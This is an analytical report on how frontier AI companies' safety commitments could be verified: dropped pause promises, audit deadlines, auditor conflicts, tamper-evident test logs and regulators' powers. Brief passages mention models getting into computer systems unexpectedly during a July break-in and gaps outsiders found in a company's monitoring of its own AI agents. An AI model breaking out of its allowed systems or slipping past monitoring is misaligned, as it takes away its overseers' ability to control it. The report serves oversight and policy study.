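OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework at the same time as the pause. Compliance is hard to measure when a company can change the rules it is supposed to follow. Suppose a framework contains ten promises. In March the company deletes two that it is about to miss, and it keeps the other eight all year. A reviewer would correctly find full compliance using the December text and 80% compliance using the January text.

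The Future of Life Institute's panel accused four companies of weakening their commitments. Early frameworks generally said that a company would stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The panel found that Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors. The panel also found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

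Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had said that a model with certain abilities would need certain safeguards, and that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that a rule that forces a costly pause creates "enormous" pressure to declare that a model lacks the dangerous ability. He didn't believe that Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

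Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. A stricter promise gives a company more to gain from a false report, just as a valuable contract does for a defence contractor, and a company that tests its models honestly under a weak promise may be safer than one that tests them dishonestly under a strong one. But the argument would equally suit a company that just wants to keep developing its models, and outsiders can't check which explanation is right without seeing the tests.

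Anthropic also has two sets of rules, its voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it complied, but would learn little about whether it had followed the more demanding voluntary policy.

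Revisions can also strengthen a framework. Google DeepMind's update added rules on manipulation, on models that pursue their own aims and on models that staff use internally, even as the company weakened its promise to pause. Meta's update promises to publish a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had good reason to change its 2023 framework, which could hardly have anticipated the July incident. The problem is that each company decides what to change in its own framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI companies define safety, judge whether they meet their own definition and revise their commitments unilaterally, while the people affected have no practical way to object.

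The Seoul commitments are a fixed standard against which companies' frameworks can be compared. They allow companies to revise their frameworks if they explain why, but the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds has no exception for what competitors do. A company that makes pausing depend on what competitors do has therefore adopted a framework weaker than its Seoul promise. It breaks the promise only if it goes ahead with such a model, and it can avoid breaking it by raising the threshold.

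The scorers deal with rewritten rules in different ways.

| Scorer | What it measures companies against | Effect when a company weakens its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The fixed White House text of 2023 | None |
| METR | Whether a framework exists | None, as long as some framework remains |
| Stelling and colleagues | Criteria from other industries | A lower rating for the new text, whether or not the company follows it |
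| Future of Life Institute | Each expert's own judgement, twice a year | A lower grade if the reviewers think it matters enough |
| Gallagher and the Midas Project | The company's own rules, old and new | The group records changes as well as violations |

Scoring companies against a fixed text gives the most comparable results over time, but the White House commitments don't cover pausing, so Wang and colleagues' method would have missed the change that most worried the panel. The panel noticed the change, yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, as in the previous edition, and its framework still got the highest grade of the nine. Readers who looked only at the grades would not have known that the company had dropped its most important promise. The Midas Project's record of changes avoids this problem by showing the old text, but campaigners decide which changes count as a retreat.

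## What would it take to verify frontier AI commitments?

The six companies behind the Joint Commitment have promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. On 3 December 2026 they agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists five deadlines. An outsider could check on the day whether some of them had been met, but would mostly have to take the company's word.

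| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap exists and how specific it is |
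| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | Whether the company says the committee met |

A company could miss the date without strictly breaking the last promise. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have their committees meet by then.

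Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. An auditor who starts on 31 December has a month before the committee meets, and the company's own standards for its controls aren't due until that deadline. The first meetings can therefore review little more than plans and documents. An audit of whether the controls worked over the six months from 31 January couldn't finish before August 2027.

### Who picks the auditors, and what will they see?

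The companies will pick their own auditors, so the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat applies here too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that nobody has defined who is qualified to do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. The lack of standards is real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from strict rules about who may do them.

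It is also unclear how much the auditors will see. According to the White House, the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is understandable after the July break-in at Hugging Face. An audit limited to those controls might not cover older promises, such as protecting model weights or testing a model before release, so a company could pass it while breaking its Seoul commitments.

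The auditors' reports will go to a committee of the company's directors. The terms announced so far do not require the reports to be published, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

### Six choices in designing a review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked through most of these questions in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, more than a year before the accord. They set out six choices and suggested three levels of ambition for each.

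| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What evidence they see | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and the technical systems |
| How they grade compliance | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of controls | Against a full list of controls |
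| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What happens after a failure | No delay to any model | The company delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | The company delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

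Most of the minimalist column would satisfy the Joint Commitment, but its evidence would not, because an auditor can't judge from an organisation chart whether controls are operating as intended.

Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off between two kinds of skill. Accounting firms know how to test controls and resist a client's arguments, but few of their staff know how to measure a model's hacking ability. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them, and Desai also thinks a review needs both. This seems right, though one of the Homewood paper's fourteen authors works at METR. Specialist evaluators often depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test, so they need conflict-of-interest rules as much as accountants do.

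Disclosure matters most to people outside the company. If a company announces only that a review took place, readers will probably assume it went well, even if the reviewer found ten failures. Such an announcement may be worse than saying nothing. Publishing the result is much more useful, provided the company includes the review's scope and criteria.

An annual review is easy to plan, but it can find problems late. If a company releases an untested model on 10 January and the reviewer arrives in December, people will have used the model for eleven months. A review before each major release would catch the problem before people used the model, but it would delay the release and give the company a reason to call its next model a minor update. One compromise is an annual review plus a quick check of dates and signatures at every release.

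To address uneven rigour, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. The first level would be the minimum for frontier AI, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If the six companies had to state the level of their audits, readers could at least tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. The audits would also cover the whole organisation, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models that only its staff use.

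### Did the company test the model before release?

Nearly every frontier company promises to test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Outsiders can see the published results and the release date, but not when the tests took place. A reviewer with access to the company would need six kinds of record.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every model release, with dates | The software that makes models available to users | A model missing from the safety team's list |
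| The version tested and the version released | The system that stores the models | Tests on an earlier version |
| Every test run, including abandoned ones | The computers that ran the tests | Late tests, or repeated runs until one passed |
| The thresholds in force that day | The framework's edit history | A limit that the company raised after seeing the results |
| The decision to release | The signed approval and any exceptions | An approval signed before the results arrived |
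| What staff remember | Confidential interviews and messages | Pressure to hurry, or warnings that managers ignored |

A company releases few enough models that the reviewer can examine them all and sample only from the thousands of test runs. The first record should also include the date staff began using each model, since OpenAI has disclosed that some outside testing finished only after broad internal use. Whether that breaks a promise depends on whether the company's framework counts internal use as deployment.

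The last record is the least tidy but may be the most informative. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without the appropriate security checks. A reviewer who read only the approved policies would have missed this. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. But they may also censor themselves, especially if a company lawyer sits in on the interview.

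The reviewer then has to grade what the records show. The simplest method is to read the framework and judge whether the company followed it. A second is to turn the framework into specific controls and check each one. Homewood and colleagues also describe a third, in which the reviewer rates how mature each process is and compares the rating with a target. A team that tests models ad hoc would rate lower than one that follows a written procedure and corrects its mistakes.

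Even with specific controls, the result depends on how the reviewer counts. Suppose a company releases eight models and the reviewer checks four controls for each: the tests finished before release, they covered every risk in the framework, the company tested the version it released, and a named executive approved it. Seven models pass all four, and the eighth fails only because its tests finished three days after release. The company has passed 31 of 32 checks (97%), seven of its eight models passed every check (88%), and three of the four controls were met for every model (75%). A company that reports one percentage will probably choose the first. The reviewer should publish the number of failures and describe each one.

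### Proving that nobody changed the records

These records are good evidence only if nobody has rewritten them. A company can show this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function it is impractical to make another file with the same fingerprint.

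On the day the tests end, the company sends a regulator or auditor the fingerprints of the test logs and the model file. A year later, the reviewer recomputes them inside the company. If the fingerprints match, the files existed when the tests ended and nobody has altered them since. The reviewer can also compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the released one. The company would have to explain any mismatch. It wouldn't prove cheating, because companies often compress a model before release.

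The company reveals almost nothing by doing this, since nobody can reconstruct a long file from its fingerprint. But if a record is very short, such as "pass" or "fail", an outsider can compute the fingerprint of each word and see which one matches, so the company should add a long random number to the record before fingerprinting it.

A company could also fingerprint 20 test runs and later show the reviewer only the best one. To prevent this, each new entry in the log can include the fingerprint of the entry before it. A regulator that holds the latest fingerprint can then detect if an entry has been deleted, but not if the company never logged a test.

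A fingerprint also cannot show that a record is true. If an engineer writes "passed" beside a test that never ran, the fingerprint will protect the false entry as well as it would a true one. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, allows a company to prove that a particular calculation on a secret file gave a particular result, without revealing the file. A company could use this method to prove that its model scored 49% on a test, but not that the test measured anything important.

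The methods also depend on the underlying cryptography staying secure. AI companies have recently made discoveries relevant to its security. On 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat.

### What happens after a bad finding?

A review reduces risk only if the company acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out whether companies act on reviews. Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard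 under the companies' own frameworks.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is probably too high as an estimate of how often companies do nothing. A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the people who found it, would appear to have ignored them. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 cases, the share without a response would fall to 43%. Companies also have some security reasons for not describing a fix in detail.

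Even so, the study exposes a weakness in the present arrangements, under which companies don't have to reply to findings. It compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. An AI code could simply give a company 30 days to accept each finding and set a date for the repair, or to reject it with reasons. The reviewer would then check the repair. A researcher could count the replies, the rejections and the failed repairs, and a company that didn't reply would have failed to follow the procedure.

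### Audits that companies can't refuse

A company can drop a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A legal duty keeps the audits going after a bad result, but it doesn't guarantee that they are good. An audit against a vague framework will still be easy to pass if the company wrote the framework and chose the auditor.

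Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to investigate any provider of general-purpose AI models, though it doesn't audit every company each year. Under the AI Act, it can request access to a model or its source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to false or misleading answers to information requests. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

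These powers would make a false statement to the AI Office very risky if the Office had a realistic chance of detecting it. So far it has sent requests for information, and a company's answer is another self-report, though one that is much riskier to get wrong. To find out how accurate the answers are, the Office would have to inspect some companies it has no reason to suspect.

The US Congress is considering rules of its own, including two proposals that have not become law. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make companies embed outside evaluators in their development work. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the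 companies.

Government examiners can have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department has an independent centre for testing advanced AI, CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants to show that its accord is working, or that American companies are ahead of China's, might not welcome a finding that an American company has broken its promises. A mandatory scheme needs protection from government influence as well as industry influence.

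### An industry standards body

Some company leaders would prefer that the industry set up its own inspector. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

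FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It depends on its members for money, but a single member can't choose its inspector or switch to another one. Reformers in Gujarat achieved roughly the same thing with a central fund and random assignment. Unlike companies that sign a voluntary code, brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body without compulsory membership and government supervision would lose its power over any company that preferred to leave.

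The proposed body would mainly test models, which is different from verifying commitments. A tester might find that a model refuses dangerous requests without learning whether the company tested it before release, protects its weights or follows its own rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to verification when he proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. These teams could see ordinary working records all year, but they may start to adopt the company's views if they share an office with its staff for long enough.

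Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills and, unlike a hired auditor, would want to find faults. But they might be too eager to find them, and the tested company would worry about what they learned. Testing by rivals could therefore work for a model that is about to become public, but hardly for its training records or security logs.

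### Secrecy, security and a shortage of auditors

A reviewer who can see a company's security settings may learn how to get around them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. They recommend that companies vet reviewers, log every file that reviewers open, keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room and give each reviewer access only to what they need for their part of the work.

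Most reviews can also avoid the greatest danger, which is exposing the model weights. For example, a reviewer checking when a company tested a model needs only the test logs. Giving reviewers access is often worth the risk because they can find weaknesses before a thief does. In 2026, outside researchers examined one frontier company's monitoring of its own AI agents and found gaps.

Reviews also take the time of senior managers, lawyers and engineers, and some of that work is the same for a company of 100 people as for one of 10,000. The fee would hardly matter to OpenAI or Google, but it could keep small developers from joining a code. Homewood and colleagues suggest a lighter review for developers with small budgets, and Desai also wants the standards to stay practical for them.

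Money can't quickly solve the shortage of auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists rapid growth in their number as a condition for its proposals to work, along with credible oversight of auditors and clear liability rules. The Joint Commitment will create six clients at once, and Illinois will add to the demand in 2028. The EU Code already allows for a shortage by letting a signatory go without outside evaluation if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The Pentagon's outside certification scheme also faced the risk of a shortage before its suspension.

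Some firms are adapting existing audits to AI. Desai describes a joint service that pairs SOC 2 reports, familiar from cloud computing, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could expand auditing capacity faster than training a new profession, but certifying an AI agent that a customer uses may provide little evidence about the risks of the most advanced models inside a laboratory.

Even with more auditors, no test can establish that a model is safe. A tester who gets a model to write working malware has shown that it can. If every attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have used the wrong instructions, too little time or poor tools. Sampling ordinary use has a similar limit. If a tester checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations are harmful, but that could still mean up to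 100,000 in every 100 million.

A compliance review can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, on the right model and at the right time, but not that the model is harmless. The auditor should state this in the first paragraph of its opinion, because customers and politicians will otherwise take "complied with its safety framework" to mean that the model is safe.

### Is a voluntary start good enough?

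Supporters of the Joint Commitment can reasonably point to its speed. The companies signed in September and should have auditors by the end of December, whereas developers in Illinois will have well over a year between the signing of the state's law and their first compulsory audit. Nobody yet knows which criteria work for auditing a frontier AI company, so a law that set them now might set the wrong ones. The signatories also left room for more. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line from the accord about possibly turning its steps into law over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as "a start".

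Some people who had no part in the accord support it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step but said it leaves other questions open. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally distrusts regulation. But a person can favour self-regulation and still think that the public has to see how it works. In the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño*, Londoño argued that the government's voluntary framework for testing AI won't reassure anyone because it is unpublished.

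A subtler argument for the voluntary approach is that companies may be franker with an auditor they have hired than with an inspector who can fine them. Short and Toffel's findings on threats and self-policing lend this some support. But close surveillance also mattered in their study, so their results fit a scheme with frequent inspections and mild penalties better than one with no inspections.

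Critics doubt that companies will act on bad news unless forced to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that this put too much faith in self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology was more hopeful about outside evaluators, but told Rubio-Licht that they can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen wanted common ways of measuring risk, a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

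The critics have the stronger evidence on whether reports will be reliable. Under the Joint Commitment, companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody has arranged rechecking, so it lacks the main changes that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. The competition that critics describe has already led some companies to weaken their promises to pause. Supporters have the better case on timing and on how little anyone knows about the right criteria.

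Both could be right if the voluntary audits produce information that lawmakers can use. Yearly counts of device makers' disclosure policies did this in Britain, where a law followed. In 2027 the six companies could do something similar, without revealing a trade secret, by publishing the auditor's name and fees, the audit's scope and criteria, and the number of failures found and fixed. They could also let a second firm, which they didn't choose, repeat a random tenth of the tests. If their results usually matched, the case for compulsory access would be weaker.
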